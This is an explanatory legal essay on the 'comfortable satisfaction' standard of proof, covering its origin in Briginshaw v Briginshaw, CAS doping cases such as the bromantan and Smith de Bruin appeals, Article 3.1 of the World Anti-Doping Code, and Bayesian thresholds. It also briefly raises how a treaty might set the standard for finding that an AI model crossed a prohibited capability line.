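# The comfortable satisfaction standard of proof in sports arbitration, and what standard should govern findings that an AI model crossed a prohibited threshold

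## What a standard of proof decides

Comfortable satisfaction is the standard of proof an anti-doping organisation must meet when it accuses an athlete of a violation. It is higher than the ordinary civil standard and lower than the criminal one, and the hearing panel must apply it with the seriousness of the allegation in mind. The phrase goes back to *Briginshaw v Briginshaw*, an Australian divorce case of 1938. It spread through sport by way of the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) in Lausanne and the World Anti-Doping Code (the Code), the common rulebook of Olympic sport. How much the standard demands is still disputed.

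A law or treaty that forbids AI models above a defined level of ability raises a similar question. Someone has to decide whether a particular model crossed the line, and the drafters have to choose how sure that person must be before finding that it did. No treaty or tribunal appears to have settled this.

### Burden, standard and the parties to a doping case

A trial can only partly reconstruct a past event. Williams (2003), in *Burdens and Standards in Civil Litigation*, distinguishes two rules for handling the remaining doubt. The burden of proof determines which party loses if the tribunal cannot decide. The standard of proof determines how convinced the tribunal must be before it treats a fact as established.

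Williams illustrates the burden with an Australian case, *Nesterczuk v Mortimore*. On a straight, level road, two cars collided head-on, and each driver claimed that the other had swerved. The trial judge could not tell who was right, so he dismissed both the claim and the counterclaim. On appeal, the drivers' lawyers argued that he should have split the blame. The High Court refused to do so because the evidence did not point to shared fault either. Both claims failed because each driver had the burden of proving his own.

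The burden in this sense stays with the same party throughout. The tactical burden, Williams's term for the practical need to answer unfavourable evidence, shifts during a hearing. An athlete who says nothing after a positive test will probably lose, but the anti-doping organisation still has to prove the violation.

Common-law countries have standards of proof that differ in strictness. On the balance of probabilities, which American lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence, a tribunal may find a fact if it thinks the fact more probable than not. If the probabilities are equal, the party with the burden of proof fails, as Lord Denning said in a passage quoted in *The civil standard of proof* (Schweizer, 2013). The criminal standard, proof beyond reasonable doubt, allows only fanciful or speculative doubts. Comfortable satisfaction lies between the two, as does the American standard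 of "clear and convincing evidence", which courts apply when, for example, a state wants to end a parent's rights over a child.

In a doping case, an anti-doping organisation, such as an international federation or a national anti-doping agency, brings the charge before a hearing panel. No state prosecutor takes part, and the athlete answers under rules that she accepted by competing. *Legal Constraints on Evidence in Anti-Doping* describes the Code's rules of evidence as a system of private agreements, within limits that national law may impose. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) maintains the Code and can appeal to CAS against decisions it considers wrong. Boog and Chadanian (2024), in *Arbitration at the Court of Arbitration for Sport*, call CAS the pre-eminent institution for sports arbitration. The Asser International Sports Law Blog reported that WADA appealed to CAS in 2015 after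 an Australian football tribunal cleared 34 current and former players of one club.

The most familiar doping case is a positive test, where a laboratory finds a prohibited substance in an athlete's sample. Liability is then strict, so the organisation must prove the physical facts but need not show that the athlete meant to take the substance, knew of it or was careless. A CAS panel explained in *World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) v. International Canoe Federation (ICF) & Nikolay Lipkin* that liability is strict because every athlete has a duty to keep prohibited substances out of his or her body.

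In a non-analytical case there is no positive test. The organisation may then rely on "any reliable means, including admissions" (the Code, quoted in *CAS Doping Jurisprudence Issues*, 2020), which can include witnesses, messages or records. The standard of proof matters most in these cases. According to *Circumstantial Evidence Cases in Sports* (2006), their outcome depends largely on the weight of the circumstantial evidence and the standard the panel applies to it.

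### Where to set the bar

A panel that demanded certainty would never ban anyone, and one that acted on suspicion would ban many innocent athletes. Decision theory offers a way to choose a point between these. Let *p* be the probability, on all the evidence, that the athlete committed the violation. If the panel finds against her, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost of error is (1 − *p*) × C(false finding). If it clears her, the expected cost is *p* × C(missed violation). A finding against her is the cheaper course when

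*p* > C(false finding) / [C(false finding) + C(missed violation)].

Here each cost means how much worse the error is than the correct decision, and the bar depends only on the ratio between the two costs. If the two errors are equally bad, the bar is 0.5, which is the balance of probabilities. If a false finding is three times as bad as a missed violation, the bar is 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, thought it better to acquit ten guilty people than to convict one innocent person. His ratio gives a bar of 10/11, or about 0.91, and *Instructions on Reasonable Doubt* says the common view that the criminal standard is about 90 per cent comes from that ratio.

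The required standard of proof can be much higher. Stratton (2019), in *Perfectly Safe, Five Times Out of Six*, gives the example of playing Russian roulette for $100. Five of the revolver's six chambers are empty, so the player will probably survive, but hardly anyone would think that reason enough to play. If death counts as a loss of 1,000,000 on a scale where the prize counts as 100, the player should be more than 99.99 per cent sure the chamber is empty before pulling the trigger. Stratton applies the same reasoning to asylum. A court that wrongly sends a refugee home may send him to his death, so it should be very sure that a claimant is not a refugee before it deports him.

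The standard can also fall below 0.5. If a missed violation is three times as harmful as a false finding, the formula gives 0.25, and a tribunal that followed it would act on an allegation that is probably untrue. Ordinary courts do not make findings of fact that way, although people take precautions on weaker grounds every day.

The formula does not specify how bad each kind of error is, and most of the disagreement is about that. A wrongly banned athlete may lose medals, income and the best years of a short career. Clearing a doper harms the competitors who finished behind him and weakens the deterrent effect of the rules. The standard also does not predict how many errors will occur. McCauliff (1982), in *Burdens of Proof*, reads a 95 per cent standard as a preference for letting twenty guilty people go free before one innocent person is convicted. The formula gives nineteen, a small difference,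 but either figure only expresses how much worse a wrongful conviction is considered to be than a wrongful acquittal. The number of errors depends on how many innocent people are accused and how good the evidence against them tends to be.

### Two ways in which seriousness can matter

Lawyers often say that a grave allegation needs stronger proof. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, helps to show what they might mean. In odds form it reads:

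posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds are the odds that the allegation is true before the panel looks at the evidence in the case, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the allegation is true than if it is false. Evidence found in 81 per cent of guilty cases and 3 per cent of innocent ones has a likelihood ratio of 27.

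A probability of 0.75 corresponds to odds of 3 to 1. If the prior odds are even, the panel needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 to reach that bar. If the prior odds are 1 to 9 (a probability of 0.1), it needs a ratio of 27. The table also gives the ratios for two other bars.

| Prior odds | Bar of 0.5 | Bar of 0.75 | Bar of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 1 to 9 | 9 | 27 | 81 |

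A more serious allegation may have lower prior odds, in which case the standard of proof stays the same but takes stronger evidence to meet. People make innocent mistakes more often than they commit fraud, so a court needs better evidence to conclude that a false statement was fraudulent. Stratton illustrates this with a noise in the attic. Rats holding a religious festival would make a noise with probability 0.999, while ordinary rats, which might be asleep, would make one with probability 0.6. The noise therefore favours the festival. But if the prior probability is one in a hundred for ordinary rats and one in a million for the festival, ordinary rats remain about six thousand times more likely.

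Alternatively, the seriousness of a charge may raise the standard of proof itself, because a false finding on a serious charge does more harm. This argument does not depend on the prior odds, since banning the wrong person for life is worse than reprimanding the wrong person however common the offence is.

It is hard for an outside observer to tell whether a panel considers a charge improbable or applies a high standard of proof. A panel that requires a likelihood ratio of 9 may start with a 0.1 probability that the charge is true and apply a standard of 0.5, or it may start from even odds and apply a standard of 0.9. If a panel unknowingly combines the 0.1 starting probability with the 0.9 standard, it will require a likelihood ratio of 81.

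The two arguments rest on different premises, and each premise can fail. Stratton criticises courts for assuming that serious allegations are inherently unlikely. If half the members of a team are known to have doped, a doping charge against another member is as serious as it would be anywhere else, but much more likely to be true. The argument from the harm of errors also has a gap, because a more serious charge usually makes a missed violation worse as well as a false finding. If both harms triple, their ratio stays the same, and so does the standard of proof. Stratton finds that courts consider the harm of wrongly upholding an allegation but give too little weight to the harm of wrongly rejecting it.

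Panels at the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) have mostly discussed the seriousness of an allegation in terms of the evidence needed to prove it. In the court's summary of the *Lipkin* case, the more serious the allegation, the more cogent the supporting evidence must be. A panel in a match-fixing case, *CAS 2018/A/5906 Kyle Cesare v. UEFA*, denied that there is a "sliding scale" within comfortable satisfaction and asked instead for a high degree of confidence in the quality of the evidence. But if a panel requires more evidence for a grave charge without thinking the charge any less likely to be true, it has raised the standard of proof, even if it describes the standard as fixed.

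### Putting percentages on the standards

Researchers have asked judges several times to express legal standards as numbers. *Quantifying Burdens of Proof* (Simon and Mahan, 1971) discusses a postal survey of American trial judges, about 400 of whom replied. McCauliff wrote to every federal district and circuit judge and to the Supreme Court. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) reports answers from 124 judges, nearly all from state courts, who filled in a questionnaire at training conferences between 2007 and 2012. The table gives the average answers, with standard deviations for the latest survey.

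| Survey | Judges | Balance of probabilities | Clear and convincing | Beyond reasonable doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Mahan | about 400 | 61% | – | 89% |
| McCauliff | 170 to 175 per standard | 55.3% | 75.0% | 90.3% |
| *Legal Standards By The Numbers* | 124 | 54.4% (SD 5.4) | 73.4% (SD 10.6) | 90.1% (SD 7.0) |

The averages have changed little over four decades. Under the decision rule, the latest survey's averages imply that a false finding is about 1.2 times as bad as a missed one in ordinary civil cases, 2.8 times as bad under the intermediate standard and nine times as bad in criminal trials.

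Individual judges' answers vary widely around the averages. In McCauliff's survey, 21 of 171 judges put reasonable doubt at 100 per cent, which would make conviction impossible. In 1978 Judge Jack Weinstein polled the ten judges of his federal district in New York. One put proof beyond reasonable doubt at 76 per cent, while another put the intermediate standard, clear and convincing evidence, at 75 per cent. A third called the intermediate standard elusive and unhelpful.

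Lay people separate the standards less sharply than judges do. Simon and Mahan's 69 jurors put the criminal standard at 7.9 out of 10 and the civil one at 7.3, while the judges put them at 8.9 and 6.1. Winter (1971), in *The Jury and the Risk of Nonpersuasion*, agreed with the judges on the civil standard and thought the disagreement might be a very serious defect in the system. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* reviews a later experiment with 480 adults eligible for jury service, in which participants put the prosecution's burden at only 61 per cent.

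Wording alone seems to help little. In 1985 experiments with student jurors, Kagehiro and Stanton found that verdicts did not respond as intended when they changed the legal definition of the standard. When they instead stated the standard as 51, 71 or 91 per cent, stricter standards produced fewer findings against the defendant. *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions* reports the same pattern across studies that compared the two kinds of definition.

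The threshold people state may also differ from the one they use. Schweizer tested this on judges and judicial clerks in Switzerland, where the law requires judges to be fully convinced in both civil and criminal cases. Scholars who put a number on that standard usually say 90 per cent or more. Asked directly, the participants named a high threshold. But when they decided a civil claim and stated how convinced they were, the chance that they would grant it reached one half when they were only 63 per cent convinced. The threshold Schweizer calculated from their own estimates of the harm from wrong decisions was no different from the balance of probabilities.

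Hartsough, Ginther and colleagues (2025), in *A psychometric approach to decision-making thresholds across legal and societal domains*, compared lay people's thresholds in legal, non-legal and perceptual tasks. Participants demanded more evidence in the legal setting even when the researchers made the consequences of the outcomes equally serious, so consequences do not fully explain how much evidence people require.

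None of these studies covers comfortable satisfaction, and there seems to be no published survey that asks sports arbitrators to put a percentage on it. The nearest comparison is the American intermediate standard, at roughly three quarters. Applying that figure to comfortable satisfaction is a guess by analogy, because the phrase "between the balance of probabilities and reasonable doubt" could also mean 60 or 85 per cent.

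Many lawyers think it is a mistake to express a standard of proof as a probability. In their view, the standard describes a state of mind, and a tribunal is either persuaded or not. Judges who wrote to McCauliff complained that percentages mislead because the judgement is qualitative, and one said that the only meaningful question is whether the factfinders are satisfied. Judge Richard Posner doubted that jurors would deliberate better if they had to ask whether guilt was 75, 95 or 99 per cent probable. German and Swiss law start from the judge's personal conviction, and the phrase "comfortable satisfaction" fits that tradition rather well.

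An invented case illustrates a harder version of the objection. Suppose investigators establish that 80 per cent of the riders in a race doped, and know nothing else about any of them. The probability that any one rider doped then exceeds 0.75. Yet most lawyers would think it plainly unjust to ban a named rider on that basis, since none of the evidence is about him. If they are right, a high probability is not enough for proof.

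Stratton uses the calculations to expose assumptions and to keep the standard of proof separate from the strength of the evidence needed to meet it. He does not want judges to do sums in court. According to *Civil liability and the 50%+ standard of proof*, model jury instructions in 21 of 47 American jurisdictions already explain the civil standard as a probability above one half. Schweizer's results also suggest that describing the judge's required state of mind in demanding terms does not by itself lead to demanding decisions. It seems reasonable to use the percentages as a check on what a tribunal is doing, while still requiring evidence about the particular athlete.

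## From an Australian divorce case to the Olympic tribunal, 1938 to 1999

### The Briginshaw divorce

Frederick Briginshaw asked the Supreme Court of Victoria for a divorce, alleging that his wife Clarice had committed adultery with a man named Crawford. His case rested on accounts of conversations, with nothing in writing. When the High Court of Australia heard his appeal in 1938, Chief Justice Latham described the difficulties of the trial judge, Justice Martin, who had read the evidence several times and found the case harder each time. All the witnesses had given their evidence well, the wife had denied the allegation on oath, and neither party had called a man named Lamprill, whose evidence Martin thought was key. "I do not know what to believe," Martin said. He added that in a civil case he might well consider that the probabilities favoured the husband, but he was not satisfied beyond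 reasonable doubt, so he dismissed the petition.

The husband's lawyers argued that Martin had applied the criminal standard to a civil claim. The law was unsettled. Courts in New South Wales had required proof of adultery beyond reasonable doubt, and in 1842 an English judge, Dr Lushington, had described a charge of adultery against a wife as effectively a criminal proceeding. Crawford's barrister asked the High Court to apply the criminal standard or something close to it. He argued that there were three standards of proof: the criminal, the ordinary civil and one inherited from the church courts. The husband's lawyers said there were only two.

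Latham relied on Victoria's Marriage Act, which required the court to "satisfy itself, so far as it reasonably can" about the facts alleged. The same words applied to desertion, and no authority suggested that a spouse had to prove desertion as if it were a crime. He also cited a nineteenth-century House of Lords ruling that adultery, though a grievous sin, was not a crime, and that criminal precedents had no authority in a divorce court. He concluded that the ordinary civil standard applied, subject to what he called a rule of prudence that a tribunal should act with much care and caution before finding so serious an allegation proved.

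Sport later adopted a phrase from Justice Rich. He wrote that a charge of adultery required careful weighing of testimony and "a comfortable satisfaction that the tribunal has reached both a correct and just conclusion", but not the certainty that a criminal court needs. In his view, "slender and exiguous proofs" would not satisfy a prudent mind.

Courts more often quote Justice Dixon, who wrote that a tribunal must feel "an actual persuasion" of a fact before it can find it. A "mere mechanical comparison of probabilities" was not enough if the tribunal did not believe the fact was real. A court that took this literally could not ban a rider merely because 80 per cent of the field had doped. A Saskatchewan decision adopted Dixon's passage in 2017, and Alexi's *What is the test for proving an allegation of sexual assault?* reproduces it.

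Dixon then named three considerations that affect whether a tribunal should be reasonably satisfied: how serious the allegation is, how inherently unlikely the event is, and how grave the consequences of the finding would be. His illustration, included in Legal Help Desk Lawyers' *Briginshaw v Briginshaw [1938] HCA 34*, is that evidence that would settle which of two dates an admitted event took place on might not persuade a sensible person that someone had done something gravely immoral. The example is persuasive, but the two findings differ in both likelihood and stakes. Either date may be about as likely as the other, whereas grave wrongdoing is usually improbable, and a mistake about a date usually does less harm. Dixon listed unlikelihood and consequences together and did not say that unlikelihood concerns the prior odds while consequences concern the bar for proof.

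The High Court held that the criminal standard did not apply, yet it upheld the dismissal of the petition. Latham would have ordered a new trial because Martin had never decided the case on the correct standard. Rich thought instead that Martin had probably leaned towards thinking adultery more likely than not, but had still not felt reasonably satisfied that it had happened. On that reading, a judge may think an allegation probable and still be right to reject it. That is difficult to reconcile with a 50 per cent bar, even though the judges described the standard as a civil one.

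### How Australian courts read the case

Dixon observed that the common law had not definitely developed a third standard of persuasion, in a passage excerpted in vLex's *Briginshaw v Briginshaw*. Later Australian courts accepted this and weighed the seriousness of an allegation when deciding whether a party had met the balance of probabilities. Nowlan says that the case created no third standard but made the civil standard somewhat more flexible.

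In *Helton v Allen* (1940), a civil jury had to decide whether a man acquitted by a criminal court had unlawfully killed the person whose will benefited him, because a killer cannot take under his victim's will. The High Court of Australia held that the jury did not have to be convinced beyond reasonable doubt, but it still found a mistrial because the judge's directions would have led the jury to disregard the gravity of the issue. A civil court therefore had to take the gravity of an alleged killing into account, even though the same standard of proof applied to ordinary civil disputes.

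The High Court of Australia reaffirmed its position on adultery in *Wright v Wright* (1948). Latham, Rich and Dixon followed *Briginshaw* and declined to follow *Ginesi v Ginesi*, an English decision of that year. Justice McTiernan dissented. In *Rejfek v McElroy* (1965) the court turned to fraud, which judges had often said required "clear" or "cogent" proof. According to the extract in Sterling Law's *Refjek v. Mcilroy (1965) 112 CLR 517*, those words describe the evidence needed to produce actual persuasion on the balance of probabilities.

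Rich's phrase also remained in use. In an adultery appeal from about 1958, the High Court of Australia described a trial judge who had refused to find adultery because he did not feel "that comfortable satisfaction" he thought necessary. The judge had heard evidence from a private inquiry agent who had followed a couple and, on one view of the evidence, had burst in too soon. In another adultery appeal before the High Court, counsel cited both Rich and Dixon in *Briginshaw* to argue that a preponderance of probabilities was not enough by itself, although the criminal standard did not apply.

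*Neat Holdings v Karajan Holdings* (1992), which Stratton cites alongside *Rejfek*, contains the fullest explanation of why this is not a third standard. Four High Court judges said the standard remains the balance of probabilities even when a party alleges fraud or a crime, but the strength of the evidence needed to meet it may vary. In their view, calls for clear or strict proof reflect the ordinary perception that people do not usually commit fraud or crimes, and a reluctance to make such findings lightly. The first reason concerns prior probability. The second could concern the harm of a wrong finding, but the judges did not say how much weight it should have on its own.

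Parliament put the rule into statute in 1995. Section 140 of the Evidence Act requires a court to find a civil case proved if it is satisfied on the balance of probabilities. Under subsection (2), the court must consider the nature of the claim or defence, the nature of the subject matter and the gravity of what a party alleges. The list omits Dixon's "inherent unlikelihood", but it is not exhaustive, and courts still use *Briginshaw* to interpret the subsection.

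The rule applied even in the extreme case of Ben Roberts-Smith, a decorated former soldier who sued newspapers for defamation over reports that he had committed war crimes in Afghanistan. The publishers had to prove that the reports were substantially true. Graham, in *Roberts Smith v Fairfax Media Publications Pty Limited Appeal 2025 FCAFC 67*, calls the allegations arguably among the most serious possible in a civil case, but the courts still applied the balance of probabilities, with the care that section 140 requires. The Full Court of the Federal Court dismissed Roberts-Smith's appeal in 2025. A litigant in an Australian civil court can thus establish that someone committed murder without meeting the criminal standard of proof.

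### Bromantan at the Atlanta Games

CAS sent a temporary division of twelve arbitrators to the 1996 Olympics to resolve disputes, normally within 24 hours. Kaufmann-Kohler (1997), the division's president, describes its work in *Arbitration and the games*. The division's most difficult case concerned two Russian bronze medallists, the swimmer Andrei Korneev and the wrestler Zakhar Gouliev. Both had tested positive for bromantan, and the International Olympic Committee (IOC) disqualified them on 28 July. They appealed the next day.

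The two athletes no longer disputed that they had taken bromantan, and under strict liability their reasons did not matter. But The Moscow Times' *Russians Fume as 3rd Olympian Disqualified* reported that the drug was not on the IOC's list. The IOC's Medical Commission had learned of it only in June 1996 and in July proposed to treat it as related to the prohibited stimulants. Whether the athletes had committed a violation therefore depended on whether bromantan was a stimulant. The Russian Olympic Committee claimed that it had recommended the drug to strengthen athletes' immune systems in Atlanta's heat and humidity.

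The circumstances looked bad for the athletes. According to the summary in Doping.nl's *CAS OG_1996_03 Andrei Korneev vs IOC*, Russian athletes had used bromantan covertly for years, apparently including at the 1988 and 1992 Games. Bromantan was made for the Russian military, and outsiders knew of it only because one Russian athlete in Canada had disclosed using it in March 1996. Korneev and Gouliev had declared their vitamins at doping control but not the bromantan, and denials continued after the laboratory had found it. The small scientific literature, all in Russian, would reasonably lead a scientist to think that bromantan had stimulant qualities.

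The panel accepted that all this naturally gave rise to suspicion. It allowed the appeals anyway, because the behaviour could show only what the users believed about bromantan, not whether they were right. A person who thinks a drug is a banned stimulant has a reason to hide it whether or not it has that effect. The secrecy would therefore be almost as probable if bromantan merely had a reputation as a stimulant as if it were one, so the likelihood ratio is not far above 1.

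The panel perhaps went slightly too far when it said that the circumstances were not, by themselves, evidence of the drug's qualities. People who have used a drug for eight years may know something about what it does, so their belief has some value, but it is weak evidence on a question of pharmacology that can be studied directly. The panel had appointed its own scientific expert, who reported within 24 hours and gave evidence twice. The expert could not rule out that the athletes had taken the drug only for their immune systems. According to Kaufmann-Kohler, the scientific evidence was not certain enough to justify a sanction as serious as taking away an Olympic medal.

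On 4 August, the last day of competition, the panel set aside the disqualifications. *Russian Athletes Reinstated* (1996), an Associated Press report in the Roanoke Times, said that the court had given the athletes "the benefit of the doubt", a phrase more common in criminal trials. The panel also urged the Russian Olympic Committee to stop using bromantan immediately, in view of "the probability" that it could be classified as a stimulant. If the panel meant that bromantan was more likely than not a stimulant, the IOC would have won on the balance of probabilities, but the panel may have meant only that there was a real possibility.

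Later CAS panels remember the case for its statement of the standard. The accusing body had to prove each ingredient of an offence to the court's "comfortable satisfaction", bearing in mind the seriousness of the accusation. That phrase matches Rich's, and the attention to seriousness resembles Dixon's. Kaufmann-Kohler names the panel as Vince Bruce of Australia, Gérard Rasquin of France and Barbara Shycoff of the United States, and Bruce was the only Australian in the division. He probably brought the phrase with him, but no member of the division appears to have said so. The arbitrators also met daily to discuss legal questions and develop a common approach, so another of them could have proposed it or helped to word it.

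### Four Chinese swimmers and a private-law argument

Arbitrators who had served in the Atlanta division brought the formula to the rest of CAS. Two of them, Michael Beloff, an English barrister, and Mingzhong Su of China, sat on the panel in the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS 98/208 N., J., Y., W. / Fédération Internationale de Natation (FINA)* (1998), with Beloff presiding. FINA, the international swimming federation, had suspended four young Chinese swimmers for two years after they tested positive for triamterene, a banned diuretic.

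The swimmers blamed Actovegin, a supplement made from calf blood, and argued that FINA had to exclude it as the cause. A laboratory in Lausanne found a faint signal in one of three extracts of the tablets but could not confirm that it was triamterene. If it was, the tablet contained about 2.5 nanograms, and a swimmer would have needed at least 0.25 milligrams, the amount in 100,000 such tablets, to produce the concentration in the urine samples. The panel rejected the argument that a federation must eliminate all other possibilities.

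Beloff's panel adopted the Atlanta formula for the standard of proof and added that it was "less than criminal standard, but more than the ordinary civil standard". It rejected the criminal standard on the ground that a doping charge is a matter between an association and someone who has accepted its rules, so applying that standard would confuse the public law of the state with the private law of an association. The panel limited this reasoning to disciplinary charges over conduct that is not also a criminal offence.

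The argument has considerable merit. A federation cannot imprison anyone, and it lacks the powers that help prosecutors meet a high standard, such as searching a home or compelling a stranger to give evidence. Latham had reasoned similarly when he refused to decide divorces by criminal precedents.

But the private-law argument does not justify the panel's standard, which was higher than the ordinary civil standard that would naturally apply under private law. The seriousness of the charge has to justify the difference, and that seriousness also makes a doping case resemble a prosecution. An athlete who loses may have to give up her profession, and she had little practical choice about accepting the rules. Private law also allows an association to choose the criminal standard, as the athletics federation did at the time. The panel itself borrowed from criminal law when it said that the athletes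 were presumed innocent.

### The whisky in Michelle Smith de Bruin's sample

Six months later another panel repeated the reasoning almost word for word in the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS 98/211 B. / Fédération Internationale de Natation (FINA)* (1999). The Irish swimmer Michelle Smith de Bruin was appealing against a four-year ban for tampering with a urine sample. The Atlanta division had earlier rejected an American challenge to her late entry for the 400 metres freestyle, which she then won. Yves Fortier of Canada presided over her appeal, with Beloff and Denis Oswald, who had also sat in the Chinese swimmers' case. The hearing was the first that CAS held in public, according to The Irish Times' *The CAS Statement*.

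Two sampling officers, a married couple, had arrived unannounced at the swimmer's home on 10 January 1998. She let them in and then went out of sight, for four to six minutes by their account and one or two by hers. She gave urine twice, about 30 millilitres the first time and about 70 in total. The female officer stood close by but could not see the urine leave the swimmer's body because a long, baggy fleece blocked her view. The swimmer poured the urine into the bottles herself, and she and her husband sealed the containers. In their car afterwards, the officers found that they had both noticed a smell of spirits, which reminded the wife of Irish Mist and the husband of Southern Comfort.

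The laboratory in Barcelona reported that the sample smelled very strongly of whisky and contained more than 100 milligrams of alcohol per millilitre, far more than drinking could produce. The sample was also less dense than water. Other results suggested that she had taken a substance that the body converts into testosterone.

Smith de Bruin's lawyer argued first that the sample might not be hers, and then that someone else had spiked it. The panel called these arguments inconsistent, although she was entitled to make both. It found no break in the chain of custody. The lawyer then argued that FINA had to rule out every possibility other than tampering by the swimmer. The panel answered that FINA only had to make the panel comfortably satisfied that she was the culprit.

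The panel nevertheless considered whether someone else had tampered with Smith de Bruin's sample. That person would have had to want to spoil it, know about an unannounced test, find an anonymous container in a private refrigerator, with a courier or in a laboratory, and know how to open it without leaving a trace. An independent forensic institute had tried and failed to open such containers undetected, although its expert conceded that she had not had time for every possible test. Smith de Bruin's lawyer declined to name anyone who might have done it. Smith de Bruin herself had had the opportunity, and the traces of a banned substance supplied a motive. Nobody had seen her tamper with the sample, but the panel found the circumstantial evidence sufficient and upheld the ban.

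Circumstantial evidence proved much more here than in Atlanta because the disputed fact was different. Motive, opportunity and concealment help to identify who tampered with a bottle, but they have little bearing on how a substance acts in the body.

### Did sport raise the standard?

On paper, the standard became stricter when it moved into sports arbitration. An Australian court asks whether a grave allegation is more probable than not, and takes particular care in answering. The panels of 1998 and 1999 expressly required more than the ordinary civil standard. The Atlanta formula, at least in the words that later panels quoted, does not go that far, because a judge could be comfortably satisfied that something was more likely than not. The explicit requirement came in the Chinese swimmers' case, where the panel cited only the Atlanta decision as authority.

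The ambiguity predates the standard's use in sport, however. In the judgment where he required comfortable satisfaction, Rich read the trial judge as thinking adultery probable but rightly declining to find it. A lawyer who read only that judgment could easily conclude that the standard was higher than the balance of probabilities, whatever the High Court said later. McLaren (2006), in *An Overview of Non-Analytical Positive & Circumstantial Evidence Cases in Sports*, describes how the Australian cyclist Mark French relied on both Australian authority and CAS decisions to argue for a standard between the civil and the criminal one. His panel agreed in 2005 that the charges required more than the balance of probabilities, thirteen years after the High Court had rejected that account of the Australian civil standard in *Neat Holdings*.

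The early cases give little evidence of how much higher the sporting standard was in practice. It made no difference to the result in Smith de Bruin's case. The panel believed that FINA had excluded the alternatives, even if it was required to do so, and compared the theory of an unknown saboteur to the kind of doubt that a criminal court would call unreasonable. The higher standard is more likely to have mattered in the Atlanta case, but that depends on what the panel meant by "probability".

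The formula also kept only one of Dixon's three considerations, the seriousness of the allegation. In Smith de Bruin's case the panel said that an accusation of dishonest manipulation was extremely serious, but it did not say that such conduct was rare among athletes. It also gave no weight to rumours about her or to untested evidence about her earlier samples. The harm that a wrong finding would do to her explains this caution more naturally than a belief that such conduct was rare, and that harm is a reason to raise the standard itself.

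## The World Anti-Doping Code adopts the standard, 2003 to 2006

Until the Code took effect, the standard of proof in a doping case depended on the sport. The swimming federation had to prove its case against Michelle Smith de Bruin only to comfortable satisfaction, whereas the athletics federation, the IAAF, had to prove its cases beyond reasonable doubt. McLaren adds that the federations' rules gave little guidance on what evidence would suffice, and that an accused athlete would always argue for the criminal standard. The 2003 Code replaced these different standards with one. The IAAF applied the Code from 1 March 2004, and every summer Olympic sport had accepted it by the Athens Games that August, though cycling did so only on the eve of the Games.

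### What Article 3.1 requires

Article 3.1 of the World Anti-Doping Agency's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* places the burden of proof on the anti-doping organisation. The organisation must establish a violation "to the comfortable satisfaction of the hearing panel", and the panel must bear in mind how serious the allegation is.

The next sentence sets this standard "in all cases" above a mere balance of probability and below proof beyond a reasonable doubt. A panel therefore may not ban an athlete merely because it thinks a violation slightly more likely than not, even on a minor charge, and it may not require criminal proof, even on a grave one. Between those limits, the article does not specify whether seriousness raises the standard itself or only the strength of the evidence needed to meet it.

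Under the last sentence, when the Code requires an athlete to rebut a presumption or establish particular facts, she must do so on the balance of probabilities, which is a lower standard than the organisation's. There are two exceptions, for errors in testing and procedure.

In a comment on the article, WADA compares the organisation's standard to the one that most countries apply to professional misconduct. The comparison explains the choice reasonably well, since a doctor or lawyer before a disciplinary tribunal does not risk prison but, like an athlete, may lose her livelihood. It is less reliable as a description of the law, because the comment names no country and Australian civil courts apply the balance of probabilities even to an allegation of murder. The arbitrators in the American Arbitration Association's *United States Anti-Doping Agency v. Michelle Collins* (2004) nevertheless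 traced comfortable satisfaction to Australian and other Commonwealth decisions that they said had created a stricter standard for cases about personal reputation. McLaren gives the same history in nearly the same words, although the High Court of Australia had rejected that view of Australian law in *Neat Holdings*.

The core of Article 3.1 has barely changed since 2003. The first edition already had the phrase "comfortable satisfaction", the reference to seriousness and the two limits, though it used hearing "body" where the 2021 and 2027 editions use "panel". The 2021 edition, in force until the end of 2026, applies the standard to anti-doping rule violations. The 2027 edition extends it to violations of Article 10.14.1, which bars people from taking part in sport while they are banned or provisionally suspended. A marked-up copy of the World Anti-Doping Agency's *2027 World Anti-Doping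 Code* shows the same change in a later heading, where the article number replaces the words "Ineligibility or Provisional Suspension Decisions".

The extension covers cases such as an organisation accusing a banned cyclist of entering a race under a false name. Breaking a ban is not on the Code's list of anti-doping rule violations, so the 2021 wording of Article 3.1 sets no standard of proof for that accusation. From 1 January 2027 the organisation will have to prove it to the panel's comfortable satisfaction.

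National bodies copy the article into their own rules, sometimes with small differences. New Zealand's version for 2027, the Sport Integrity Commission's *Article 3*, lists a third exception to the balance of probabilities standard that applies to athletes. This exception comes from the rules on the length of bans.

### Several standards in one case

WADA's comment on Article 3.2 lists the profile from a series of an athlete's blood or urine samples among the reliable means of proof that the article allows. It excludes lie-detector results as scientific evidence. The article also sets presumptions, including one that approved decision limits are scientifically valid, and these add further standards of proof to the same case.

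The clearest example is an athlete who blames a positive test on the laboratory. The Code presumes that an accredited laboratory followed the international standard for its work. The athlete can rebut that presumption, and the argument then has three steps.

| Who must prove it | What they must prove | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Athlete | The laboratory departed from the international standard | Balance of probabilities |
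| Athlete | The departure could have produced the positive result | "could reasonably have caused" it |
| Organisation | The departure did not cause the positive result | Comfortable satisfaction |

WADA's comment describes the middle test as "somewhat lower" than the balance of probabilities, so an athlete who has proved the departure does not have to show that it probably caused the result.

In a hypothetical case, a panel thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a laboratory stored a sample at too high a temperature and, if it did, a 20 per cent chance that the heat caused the positive result. The athlete has proved the departure, and 20 per cent is arguably enough for "could reasonably have caused". At the last step the panel treats the bad storage as established, so the probability that it did not cause the result is 80 per cent. The organisation therefore wins if comfortable satisfaction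 means 75 per cent and loses if it means 85 per cent.

If the panel had kept its doubt about the storage, the chance that the heat caused the result would have been 0.6 × 0.2, or 12 per cent, and the organisation would have met either figure. For a second athlete, the panel might think bad storage 45 per cent likely and put the chance that it would have caused the result at 50 per cent. The overall chance is then 22.5 per cent, nearly twice as high as in the first case, but this athlete fails at the first step, so the organisation never has to disprove that the storage caused the result.

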